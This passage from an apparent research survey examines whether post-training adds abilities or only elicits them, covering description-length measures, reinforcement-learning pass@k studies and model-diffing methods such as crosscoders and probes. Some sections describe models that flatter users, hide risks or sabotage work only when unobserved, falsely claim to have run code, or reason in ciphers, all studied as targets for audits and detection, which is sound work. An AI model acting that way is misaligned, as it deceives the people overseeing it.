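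The definition includes the target score, so rising scores no longer count against the hypothesis. It can hold at one score and fail at a higher one, because a short program may get a model to 72% while the last few points need far more information.

#### How to count the bits

No algorithm can find the shortest program in general, so the researchers built many programs and measured them. Each was a Python script together with whatever data it needed, and standard software libraries cost nothing. The programs adapted the model in one of three ways, matching the three lines of support for the original hypothesis:

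| What the program contains | What it does | What determines its length |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt | Adds instructions or worked examples to each question | The compressed prompt |
| Training examples | Fine-tunes the model, then answers | The compressed examples |
| Added weights | Attaches the weights, then answers | The number of weights and the precision of each |

The program compresses text using the model. A token that the model gives a probability of one in two takes 1 bit, and a token at one in a thousand takes about 10. Examples that the base model could nearly have written therefore take few bits to include, while surprising ones take many.

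The number of bits measured can depend heavily on how the change is represented. An earlier method compressed the difference between a pretrained and a fine-tuned model to about 1 bit per parameter, or 3 billion bits for a model with 3 billion parameters. The full maths dataset took only about 30 million bits, so a program that contains the data and repeats the fine-tuning is about a hundred times shorter.

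### What short programs achieved

The three pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K with an empty prompt. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. In English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations.

Most of those bits may be Python code. The script for adding a prompt takes 3,704 bits by itself. If the 4,358-bit program added a prompt, as most of the shortest programs did, only 654 bits related to mathematics. That is too few to describe how to solve word problems, but enough to show the model what sort of answer to give.

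Further gains required a much longer program. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% with about 1.2 million bits, the size of an ordinary image file, and much longer programs brought no substantial improvement. The first 4,358 bits therefore got the model to within about 6 points of the best score the researchers could reach.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared checkpoints from different stages of training. With Olmo3-7B's parameters set randomly, their best program scored 1.1% on GSM8K. With the pretrained checkpoint, their best program scored 67.6% but needed about 5 million bits. With the post-trained checkpoint, program length made little difference beyond about 10,000 bits. On instruction following, the pretrained model needed about 25 million bits to reach its best score.

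Pretraining made good performance reachable, and post-training shortened the program needed to reach it. Post-training also raised the best GSM8K score for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter open model, from 58.4% to 82.8%. The view that post-training is a small edit explains the shorter program better than it explains this 24-point gain.

#### Reasons for caution

All the lengths are upper bounds, because someone may find a shorter program, and some are very loose. Pretrained SmolLM3 reached its best maths score only with a program of $5\times10^{10}$ bits. That is about the size of the model's three billion parameters at 16 bits each, so the program was in effect a complete replacement for the model. We can learn almost nothing from its length about how little information would have been enough.

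The post-training data for both models included GSM8K-based problems and instruction-following examples built on the same rules as the test. Some of the fall in program length may therefore reflect training for these benchmarks, and post-training may not have made the models easier to adapt in general.

The "pretrained" checkpoint also comes from the end of the first training stage. Olmo3-7B then trained on about 150 billion more tokens before post-training began, and SmolLM3 on 3.2 trillion more. Since Olmo 3's mid-training includes instructions and written-out reasoning, an auditor can't attribute the whole fall in program length to post-training.

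A deeper limitation is that the definition counts the length of a program but not the computation needed to find or run it. The rules of Go and a training loop for self-play fit into a short script that can turn random parameters into a superhuman player. By this measure Go is a simple task, even though the untrained network had no skill at it. A short program therefore doesn't prove that an ability was already in the model. The definition avoids this problem in principle by requiring that the task be complex without the model. But the researchers had no practical way to estimate that complexity, so they measured only the task's complexity given the model.

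### Telling elicitation from teaching

A different measure is the amount of information a model absorbs over the course of training. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) use it in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* to distinguish an absent ability from a hidden one. The starting score can be the same in both cases, and training can raise it in both.

The method works like a message between two people. Alice has a set of questions with answers, and Bob has only the questions. They start with identical copies of the model. Alice sends each answer in a code based on the model's current predictions, so an expected answer takes few bits and a surprising one takes many. After each answer, both train their copies on it in the same way. At the end, Bob has the trained model, though Alice never sent him any of its weights.

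The excess description length is the total cost of Alice's message minus what the final model would need to encode the same number of new answers:

$$\mathrm{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)-L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\big]$$

Here $\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)$ is the loss on answer $i$ before the model trains on it, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the final model's average loss on unseen examples.

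In an invented example, two models start at 2 bits per answer and finish at 0.5 bits after 1,000 examples. The first drops to 0.5 after four examples, so it absorbs $4\times1.5=6$ bits. The second improves steadily over the whole set and absorbs about 750 bits. Both have the same scores before and after training, but the first pattern looks like elicitation and the second like teaching.

If the answers are random, the measure stays near zero, because memorising them doesn't help with new questions. But a rapid early fall doesn't prove that the model had a hidden ability. Donoway and colleagues show that learning the answer format also causes one, which an auditor could mistake for elicitation.

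*Bits That Count* applied the measure to arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. Eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and sometimes a few bits from a single example were enough to elicit it. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

Counting parameters gives a similar result. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training a few thousand to tens of thousands of parameters closed 95% of it. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 1,600 bits.

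#### Chess puzzles and ciphers

Some abilities do seem to require teaching, such as solving the hard chess puzzles in a 2025 experiment by Donoway and colleagues. Marks and colleagues cite this experiment and contrast it with a study of ciphers.

Guo et al. (2026), in *All Code, No Thought*, tested whether models can reason in encrypted text. Frontier models reasoned accurately in rot13, a well-known cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, but struggled with obscure ciphers. Models were better at ciphers that were more common in pretraining data, and more fine-tuning improved their performance only slowly.

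The two results conflict less than they first appear to. The chess result is about whether a model can learn a skill at all, while the cipher result mostly shows that post-training teaches slowly when pretraining has supplied little to build on. The model still improved on the cipher task, so that result doesn't rule out teaching a skill through post-training.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

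The dispute has been sharpest over reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that the methods of the time made models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but didn't enable them to solve new problems.

Their test was pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

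$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A base model that solves each of ten problems 3% of the time scores 3% on average, but with 256 attempts at each problem it almost certainly solves all ten. A trained model that solves six of them 90% of the time and never solves the other four scores 54% on average, but it still solves only six with 256 attempts at each.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models scored higher when $k$ was small, but their base models overtook them when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained counterpart by about 9 points at 128 attempts. During one training run, the average score on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the score with 256 attempts fell. On the 2024 AIME, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could.

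Lucky guesses could inflate a base model's score in mathematics. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems. Results were similar in programming, where it is much harder to guess a program that passes a set of tests. However, the starting models for programming and visual reasoning had already been through some post-training.

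Other parts of the case are weaker. Yue and colleagues' evidence that the trained model's reasoning was already likely under the base model is based on only 16 responses from each model to two AIME problems. Raising the trained model's sampling temperature to restore lost variety narrowed the gap but didn't close it, so reduced variety is only part of the explanation.

Whether an ability counts as new also depends on how many attempts the base model gets. With 1,024 attempts, it will probably solve a problem on which it succeeds once in a thousand tries and probably fail one on which it succeeds once in a million. Training that makes both reliable would look like elicitation in the first case and new ability in the second, though someone who can't check the answers would get little use from the base model on either problem. Picking out one response in a thousand takes about 10 bits, and picking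 out one in a million takes about 20.

#### Replies

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that standard training often stays within the base model's range, because problems the model never solves while sampling provide no correct answers to reinforce. The paper argues that a curriculum, a planned progression of training problems, can take a model beyond that range.

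Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, report that reinforcement learning can produce new skills by combining old ones. If a model can carry out two operations separately, it can learn to apply one to the result of the other. Singh concludes from this line of research that the base model has to contain the component skills, and the training tasks have to be hard enough to require combining them. Neither side of the original dispute describes a combined skill well, because all its parts come from pretraining but the base model might almost never put them together.

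Yue and colleagues left open whether longer training would eventually overtake the base model. Increasing attempts per problem from 8 to 32 helped slightly. One of the coding models they tested had trained for 832 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. Their results are good evidence about the open models of early 2025 but weak evidence about what frontier developers do now.

Even in their experiments, only the models trained with reinforcement learning stayed within the base model's range. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning beat its base model at every number of attempts, because the teacher supplied reasoning patterns the student had lacked. Whether post-training only elicits abilities the base model already has therefore depends on the kind of post-training.

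### How much compute goes into post-training

Post-training used much less compute than pretraining for DeepSeek's R1 and Olmo 3, but the split may be closer to even for more recent models. Singh reports, from an interview with the head of Xiaomi's MiMo laboratory, that pretraining and post-training received roughly equal compute for the final model. He also claims that Composer 2.5, a coding model from Cursor, used more compute for reinforcement learning than for learning from supplied text. Cursor's public description doesn't confirm this, because it combines reinforcement learning with other additional training.

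By token count, however, post-training is a small part of training. It accounts for about 45 billion of Olmo3-7B's 6.1 trillion training tokens (0.7%) and 0.3% of SmolLM3's.

Marks and colleagues expect the elicitation theory to weaken as developers scale up post-training, because more training gives a model more opportunity to learn new behaviour. But a larger share of compute doesn't necessarily mean more information. Suppose a run of reinforcement learning grades 5 million responses as right or wrong. Most of the compute goes into writing the responses, while each verdict carries at most one bit, so the full list of verdicts would fit into 625 kilobytes. Someone with that list, the starting model, the questions, the code and the random seed could repeat the whole run.

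An auditor can't infer from that small file that the run changed little. The verdicts select among things the model tried, and each selection affects what it tries next. Over a long run, a small amount of outside information can lead to behaviour very unlike the base model's, as it does in self-play.

### Abilities and values

Nearly all these measurements concern abilities. Vergara-Browne and colleagues write that they "adapt" models to tasks, rather than "align" them, to avoid confusion with AI safety. Their main tasks were mathematics, translation and instruction following. A model can improve at all three without becoming more honest or less willing to cause harm.

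A few bits may be enough to select a behaviour, but the number of bits doesn't measure how much the choice matters. Selecting one character from 1,024 equally likely ones takes 10 bits, whether the characters differ in their taste in music or in their willingness to deceive. If a base model assigns equal probability to an AI making its successor loyal to its developers or to the AI itself, selecting one of these outcomes takes a single bit. An auditor could therefore be correct that alignment was superficial, as measured in bits, even if it determined whether the model was safe.

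Making a model refuse can take very little information. The introduction that made Pythia refuse every harmful request is a very short program. But the same model would probably follow an equally short introduction describing a different character, so the fact that a short program can elicit good behaviour is no evidence that bad behaviour needs a longer one.

#### Evidence about preferences

Marks and colleagues describe a test that compares a post-trained model with its base model. A user tells the assistant that a coin flip will decide its task. Heads means calculating a probability with dice, and tails means writing a program to poison a city's water supply. The text stops just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The researchers repeated the test with 50 combinations of liked and disliked tasks, swapping heads and tails, and the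 preference for the liked task persisted. The base model typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

Here post-training seems to have added a preference that the base model didn't show. It even affected the user's words, although developers train the assistant's side of the conversation. The test doesn't show how much information this took, or whether a base model given a fuller description of Claude's character would have behaved the same way.

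Pretraining affects values too. The post-training in *Alignment Pretraining* could add more than enough information to specify a simple preference, but it didn't erase what the models had learned from documents about well-behaved AI.

Like an average divergence, these measures can miss rare changes, such as a model learning to sabotage its work only when the input suggests nobody is checking. Donoway and colleagues note that what a model learns about rare inputs adds proportionally little to their measure, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues average their score over typical inputs.

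#### Finding a disposition the model already has

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) apply the distinction between eliciting and teaching to dispositions. They train a model on blatant examples of a behaviour while updating only a small random fraction of the trainable parameters. If the model already tends to behave that way in some situations, this small update should be enough to bring the behaviour out everywhere; otherwise, doing so should require updating more parameters or training for longer.

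They first tested models with known hidden habits. Each model had learned to do something bad, such as flatter the user or leave out clear risks, only when the instructions said nobody would review the response. Ten standard attacks brought out the habit no more often in these models than in control models that had never learned it. Training 5% of the parameters separated the two groups for all five habits.

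The method also worked on dispositions nobody had planted. An earlier search had found prompts that made Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues trained the model on each behaviour. With 5% of the added LoRA parameters, the model reached 64% of the false-claims score it reached with all of them, and 0% for the other two behaviours. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, 5% was enough for expressions of distress, a known tendency of that model. Answering in Greek or constantly mentioning birds required at least 25%.

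The Greek comparison is useful because the task is easy for a large model. The method detects how ready a model is to do something, which is closer to a value than anything a maths benchmark measures. The result depends on the fraction of parameters trained, since the model learns nothing if too few are trained, and the behaviours look alike if all of them are. Kane and colleagues also haven't compared the method with other techniques in a realistic audit.

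Every model in these experiments was already an assistant, so the results don't show which dispositions came from pretraining. An auditor could find out by running the same test on the base model. If false claims about running code were just as easy to bring out there, the tendency would have come from pretraining. If they took many more parameters to bring out, post-training probably created or strengthened the tendency.

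## Comparing internal representations before and after

Kane and colleagues' test can show that a model is ready to behave badly, but not what inside the model causes this. To investigate the cause, researchers use model diffing, which means feeding the same text to the base model and the assistant and comparing their activations. This is the most direct way to test whether the assistant consists of parts that the base model already had. Researchers found that most of the thousands of concepts that early comparisons seemed to find only in the assistant were artifacts of the comparison tool.

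### Sparse autoencoders

A language model keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer updates the list by adding to those numbers. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the list has 2,304 entries. A single entry rarely means anything on its own, because the model represents far more concepts than the list has entries and spreads each concept over many of them. Interpretability researchers assume that a concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of possible lists, and that only a few concepts matter for any one token.

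A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. In the form that *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) gives, an encoder turns an activation $x$ into a long list of strengths $f_i(x)$, most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

$$\hat{x}=b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Each $i$ is a latent and $d_i$ is its direction. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction that uses few latents. Nobody labels the latents beforehand, so researchers read the texts that activate a latent most strongly to decide what it stands for. The autoencoder that OpenAI used in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) has 2.1 million latents, of which 64 are active for any one token.

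### Using the base model's dictionary on the assistant

The simplest comparison is to train an autoencoder on the base model's activations and apply it to the assistant's. If the assistant reuses the base model's directions, the autoencoder should reconstruct its activations almost as well. Researchers test this by replacing a model's activations with the reconstruction and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that the loss rose by 0.863 in the Gemma 2 2B base model and by 0.886 in its chat version. These increases are similar, but both are large. If the loss is measured in nats, as is usual, the correct next token became about 2.4 times less probable. The test also used ordinary web text, where an assistant should differ least from its base model.

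Autoencoders with similar average losses can still differ in ways that matter for safety. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared base-model autoencoders for Gemma with versions trained further on chat data. The losses were similar, but the base version reconstructed the refusal direction with a cosine similarity of 0.86, against 0.98 for the chat version (1 means the same direction). The square of the cosine similarity is the share of the direction's squared length that was captured, so the base version missed about a quarter and the chat version missed 4%.

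This method assumes that everything important in the assistant has a counterpart in the base model. A concept that only the assistant has gets no latent of its own, so it ends up in the reconstruction error or spread over unrelated latents. OpenAI still detected emergent misalignment by looking for base-model latents that became more active after fine-tuning. But *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* reports that the same approach produced no interpretable latents for Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, possibly because the two models differ too much.

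### Crosscoders and the search for new concepts

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder in 2024. It learns one dictionary for both models but gives each latent two directions, one for the base model and one for the assistant:

$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}}=b^{\text{base}}+\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{base}}\qquad \hat{h}^{\text{chat}}=b^{\text{chat}}+\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

The encoder computes the strength $f_j$ from both models' activations, and both lines use the same value. If a latent helps rebuild only the assistant's activations, training should shrink its base-model direction to length zero. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of each latent's two directions on a scale from 0 to 1. Latents near 0.5 count as shared, those above 0.9 as chat-only and those below 0.1 as base-only.

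In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained such a crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. It produced 3,176 latents that appeared to be chat-only, and the lengths fell into three distinct groups. But many of the chat-only latents had no clear meaning, and the researchers identified two ways the training loss could have pushed a latent's base-model direction to zero even though the base model had the concept.

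#### How a shared concept comes to look new

The original crosscoder keeps its latents sparse with an L1 penalty, which adds to the loss in proportion to

$$\sum_j f_j\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|+\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

Minder and colleagues call the first fault complete shrinkage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a concept contributes 1.0 to the assistant's activation and 0.3 to the base model's. For each model, training the crosscoder minimises the squared error $(c-a)^2$ plus a penalty of $0.8a$, where $c$ is the true contribution and $a$ is the crosscoder's estimate of it. The minimum is at $a=c-0.4$, or at zero if that would be negative. The estimate is therefore 0.6 for the assistant and 0 for the base model, so the latent looks chat-only even though the concept was present in the base model at 30% of the assistant's strength.

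Latent decoupling, the other fault, can affect a concept that is equally strong in both models. A crosscoder can represent the concept with one shared latent, or with a base-only latent and a chat-only latent that always activate together. If each direction has length 1 and the concept's strength is 1, the penalty is 2 either way, so training does not favor the shared latent. Minder and colleagues found such pairs in their crosscoder, with directions that matched exactly.

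To detect both faults, they developed a test called latent scaling, which finds the multiple of a latent's chat direction that best fits the base model's activations. They detected shrinkage by applying the test to the part of those activations that the crosscoder failed to rebuild, and decoupling by applying it to the part that other latents rebuilt. They then divided each result by the same measurement on the assistant, which gives a ratio near zero for a direction that the base model lacks. They accepted a latent as chat-specific only if the first ratio was below 0.2 and the second was below 0.5, so the latent in the invented example, with a first ratio of 0.3, would fail. Most of the 3,176 latents failed, and the worst affected were also the hardest to interpret.

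To fix this, the researchers replaced the penalty with a rule called BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest latents in a batch of tokens, 100 per token on average, and sets the rest to zero. Weak base-model directions are no longer penalized, so training no longer pushes them to zero. Splitting a concept takes up two of the limited places, while a shared latent takes up one, which discourages decoupling. The new crosscoder labelled far fewer latents chat-only, but most of them passed the test. The researchers saw similar effects in Llama 3 models and in a crosscoder trained by another team.

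#### The latents that survived

Several of the surviving latents relate to refusal. One activates on a request for bomb-making instructions but not on a hostile remark about French people, and another does the reverse. Other latents respond when the user states something false, asks about the model's own feelings, leaves out necessary information or specifies the answer's length.

For 40% of the chat-only latents, most activations occur on the template tokens, the markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. In one experiment, Minder and colleagues gave the chat model its own middle-layer activations at the template tokens and the base model's everywhere else. This brought its predictions at least as close to normal as adding the more chat-specific half of the latents did. An auditor who removes the markers to make the two models' inputs alike may therefore remove much of the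 difference between the models.

Chat training may not have created the concepts behind these chat-specific latents. The researchers say that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that now activates in different places. Kissane and colleagues found a working refusal direction in the base version of a larger Gemma 2 model, so some of the refusal latents may represent an existing concept that chat training moved to the start of the assistant's turn.

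### How much of the behaviour the latents explain

A readable list of latents is of limited use if the latents have little effect on what the assistant does. To measure that effect, Minder and colleagues added the chat directions of selected latents to the base model's middle-layer activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured the KL divergence from the chat model's unmodified predictions on 512 conversations. Compared with adding none, adding every latent reduced this divergence by 59% over whole responses and by 78% over the first nine tokens they scored.

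The test also showed that the repair worked. Over those early tokens, the half of the BatchTopK latents with the most chat-specific lengths closed 50% of the gap, while the other half closed 6%. In the original crosscoder, the latents that looked least chat-specific closed slightly more of the gap than those that looked most chat-specific, so the lengths did not indicate which latents mattered.

Part of the same team then tried a simpler tool in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*. For each token, they subtracted the base model's activation from the assistant's and trained a sparse autoencoder on the difference.

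| Method | Gap closed by the reconstruction | Gap closed by the reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | 60% | 60% |
| Autoencoder on activation differences | 88% | 30% |

The crosscoder's error contained as much of the behavioural difference as its latents did. The shares can total more than 100% because, for small changes, divergence grows with the square of the change, so supplying half of the missing change closes three quarters of the gap. The difference autoencoder did better, closing 82% of the gap even with only 2,304 latents.

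The gap behind the 88% figure reflects only what chat training changed in the lower half of the network, because both ends of the measurement use the chat model's upper layers. The difference autoencoder relies on subtracting one model's activations from the other's, which is reasonable for an assistant and its own base model but not for models trained separately. A direction in the difference may reflect a new concept, or an existing one that chat training strengthened or suppressed.

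Jacob and Santiago, in *SAE on activation differences*, found a suppressing latent in the same pair of models. They built a hybrid from the lower half of the base model's layers and the upper half of the chat model's. When the hybrid continued an offer of help that ended with "questions", it added "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 attempts. Strengthening the latent cut this to 2%. Researchers usually look for what a latent adds, so they could easily have missed one that makes the assistant stop saying something.

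To choose which latents to study, the researchers picked tokens where the two models' predictions diverged strongly, then calculated which latents contributed most to the divergence. They found one latent for role-play and another that made the model express uncertainty even about questions with definite answers. One of the researchers later commented that a base model and its chat version differ in too many ways for the differences to be well localised, and that closer checkpoints would be easier to compare. That advice favours comparing successive stages of post-training, though each comparison would support a narrower claim.

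### Replacing layers one by one

*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* also describes a cruder experiment that needs no dictionary. The researchers replaced the layers of the Gemma 2 2B base model, one by one, with the corresponding layers of its chat version. With half the layers replaced, the hybrid followed instructions but kept the base model's blunt style.

When the researchers asked early hybrids who had trained them, the hybrids answered "ChatGPT by OpenAI". The model did not correctly say that it was Gemma, trained by Google, until the researchers had replaced 20 to 25 of the base model's 26 layers with chat layers. The researchers suggest that the chat layers represented the speaker as a chatbot, and that the remaining base layers turned "chatbot" into the most familiar example from the pretraining text.

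This is some evidence on a question that the survey of chatbot self-identification left open. The finished Gemma answered correctly, so the hybrid's mistake probably came from the base model's layers and not from fine-tuning on ChatGPT's outputs. The result also fits an intermediate view of alignment, in which post-training selects a general role in the network's early layers and fills in the details of the particular assistant in later ones. But this is one anecdote about a small model, and the hybrid was never trained as a whole network.

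### Why narrow fine-tunes are easier to read

Nobody knows the full list of differences between a real assistant and its base model, so researchers can't check whether a diffing method found them all. They often test their methods on models trained to have a known change instead. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 such models. Some had learned false facts from synthetic documents, some had learned to give bad advice, some had learned to keep a word secret during a game, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers.

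The researchers ran 10,000 random web texts through each fine-tuned model and the model it started from, then averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. The average difference reflected the fine-tuning even though the texts were unrelated to it. When the researchers converted the difference into tokens, between 20% and 80% of the top tokens were relevant to the subject of the fine-tuning. When they added a scaled-up copy of the difference to a model trained on false facts about baking and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about cakes.

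The researchers gave this information to an AI agent and asked it to work out what the model had been trained on. With five questions to the models, the agent identified the broad purpose of the training in 91% of cases. An agent without the information did so in only 39%, even with 50 questions. The method also worked when the researchers compared the fine-tuned model with the original base model instead of the chat model they had fine-tuned, so the narrow fine-tune was detectable even among all the changes from chat training.

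This success is weak evidence about broader training, because every example in a narrow training set concerns the same subject and the model can reduce its loss by favouring that subject whatever the input. Removing this bias made the models worse on their fine-tuning data and, in two of the three models tested, better on ordinary text, as would be expected if they had overfitted. Adding one unrelated document for every ten training documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agent no longer reliably identified even the broad subject. In one small Llama model, the mixing also weakened the false beliefs themselves, so the fainter traces there may partly reflect less learning.

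Ordinary chat training, which uses varied data, left little or no trace. A method that relies on a constant shift can therefore do very well on these test models but detect nothing in a commercial assistant.

Ordinary crosscoders have the opposite difficulty. They struggle with narrow changes because only a limited number of latents can be active at once, and training gives the places to whatever reduces the total reconstruction error most. A rare, small change reduces it very little even if it has a large effect on behaviour. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, address this by adding a second loss:

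$$L_\Delta=\big\|(h^{\text{ft}}-h^{\text{base}})-(W^{\text{ft}}-W^{\text{base}})\,z_\Delta\big\|^2$$

Here $h^{\text{ft}}$ and $h^{\text{base}}$ are the two models' activations, and the matrices $W$ hold the directions for the latents $z_\Delta$, which make up the 80% of the dictionary that the method reserves for differences. The shared latents can't contribute to this loss, so the reserved ones must account for the change. The training text also includes each model's responses to general prompts. Both models process all of these responses, which makes small differences show up more often.

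In ten fine-tuned models, Delta-Crosscoder found latents that changed the trained behaviour when the researchers strengthened or weakened them. It did about as well as averaging activation differences, and it didn't need an agent to interpret the results. The researchers also added each latent's direction to the base model's activations. If that alone produces the behaviour, the base model could already act on the direction, which the lengths of a crosscoder's decoder vectors can't show. All ten models were narrowly fine-tuned, so the method's value for a real assistant is still untested.

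### Comparing circuits

Dictionaries describe what is in the activations at one layer. A circuit comparison starts from a behaviour, finds the components that produce it and checks whether they have the same function in both models. In an influential early comparison of this kind, Lee and colleagues (2024) reported that DPO left in place the components that produce toxic text in a GPT-2 model and taught the model to bypass them.

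In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied cases where a model agrees with a user's wrong answer to a factual question, although it answers correctly when the user gives no opinion. They ran Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with and without the user's opinion, copied activations from the run without the opinion into the run with it, and recorded which copies restored the correct answer.

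The opinion affected the last token's activations from about layer 12, but the model did not start retrieving its answer until layer 17. A few early attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, transmitted the opinion. Replacing the output of four of these heads with their output from a run without the opinion reduced sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5% on questions chosen because the model had answered them sycophantically.

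The researchers then repeated the analysis on the base model. Seven of the ten strongest opinion heads were the same in both models, as were nine of the ten strongest heads for retrieving answers. The retrieval heads had almost identical effects before and after post-training, at 0.117 and 0.118 on a scale where 1 means one head fully restores the original answer. The average effect of the assistant's ten strongest opinion heads rose from 0.051 to 0.116. Post-training apparently amplified an existing mechanism, as it seems to have done with refusal in the Qwen and Gemma models.

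The doubling probably overstates the amplification. Those ten heads were selected for having the strongest effects in the assistant, which favours heads whose effects had grown. Across all the early heads, a line fitted to the two sets of effects had a slope of only 1.33. The comparison also used only questions on which both models gave in, and covered only one pair of models.

The mechanism may also not count as sycophancy in the base model. That model has no stable concept of a user, so the researchers inserted the wrong answer as a plain statement in the text. Following an earlier statement is often sensible when predicting text, and it becomes sycophancy when the statement comes from a mistaken user. A second form of sycophancy, in which the user only asks "Are you sure?", relied on a largely different set of heads. Chen and colleagues didn't look for those heads in the base model, so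 it's unclear whether post-training created that mechanism or only strengthened it.

### What a model represents and how it reads it out

A model can contain the information needed for a correct answer and still answer wrongly. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked whether post-training changes the information or how the model uses it. The study compared six open base models (4 to 12 billion parameters) with their post-trained versions. One task was to say whether a person or an AI wrote a German text, and another was to judge negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China."

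Laubrock trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the right answer from a model's activations, to see what the models represented. Both the probes and the models' answers were scored by sensitivity, where 0 means no ability to separate the two classes and a negative score means sorting them the wrong way round. For negated statements, the probes reached the maximum score of 4.54 in every base model. The answers of Apertus, an open Swiss model, scored −0.88 before post-training and 4.54 after imitation training. OLMo 2's answers rose from 0.80 to 3.36.

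Post-training had the opposite effect on judgements of authorship. The probes separated the human and AI texts well, but the models' answers often scored near or below zero, and post-training lowered those scores by a further 0.34 on average. These probes are weaker evidence of what the models know, since a classifier that used only word frequencies separated the texts at least as well.

Laubrock then swapped activations between checkpoints at selected tokens. From about the middle of the network onward, swapping activations on the text itself had little effect, but swapping them on the words that follow, where the prompt asks for an answer, transferred much or all of the change. An auditor who compared the models' activations only on the text would conclude that post-training had done almost nothing.

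In the lower layers, training changed how the models represented information as well as how they used it. In OLMo 2, the activations for the negated statement alone transferred 82% of the improvement at layer 12, so imitation training had also changed how the model represented the statement. In Apertus, the text activations carried between a fifth and a half of the change in authorship judgements in some early layers. These results partly support the superficial alignment hypothesis, because much of the information was already there, but the training that changed its use also affected the lower layers.

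Hybrids of the two checkpoints sometimes behaved like neither. On textbook summaries, the Apertus base model scored 0.43 and the fine-tuned model scored −0.04. A hybrid with the first eight layers from the fine-tuned model and the upper layers from the base model scored −0.50, and one with only the first layer from the fine-tuned model scored 0.73. The Gemma hybrid could also have named OpenAI because its layers were mismatched, although its answer makes the pretraining explanation plausible.

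A training experiment showed that very little information can change the readout. Laubrock fine-tuned copies of the OLMo 2 base model on the same 20,000 conversations and 1,994 news articles, with each article labelled as human or AI writing. The labels contain at most 1,994 bits of information. Sensitivity on new articles was 4.28 after training with correct labels and 0.13 with random labels, but the probes showed almost no change in how the models represented the texts. On short chat messages, the correctly trained model's sensitivity was −0.58 because it had learned to use cues that were valid for news but misleading elsewhere.

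### Why reused representations are easier to find

Each method has an assumption built into it that affects whether the assistant looks like a small edit.

| Method | What it assumes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's autoencoder | The assistant uses the base model's concepts | Concepts that only the assistant has |
| Autoencoder trained on the assistant | One can describe the assistant first and find the differences later | Old concepts that activate in new situations |
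| Crosscoder | Important concepts account for much of the activations | Rare or small changes |
| Autoencoder on differences | The models' activations line up | Whether a change is new, stronger or suppressed |
| Average difference on random text | Training shifts the model whatever the input | Changes that depend on the situation |
| Circuit comparison | The researcher has chosen the right behaviour and prompts | Any behaviour nobody thought to test |
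| Linear probe | Information that a classifier can read matters to the model | Whether the model uses it |

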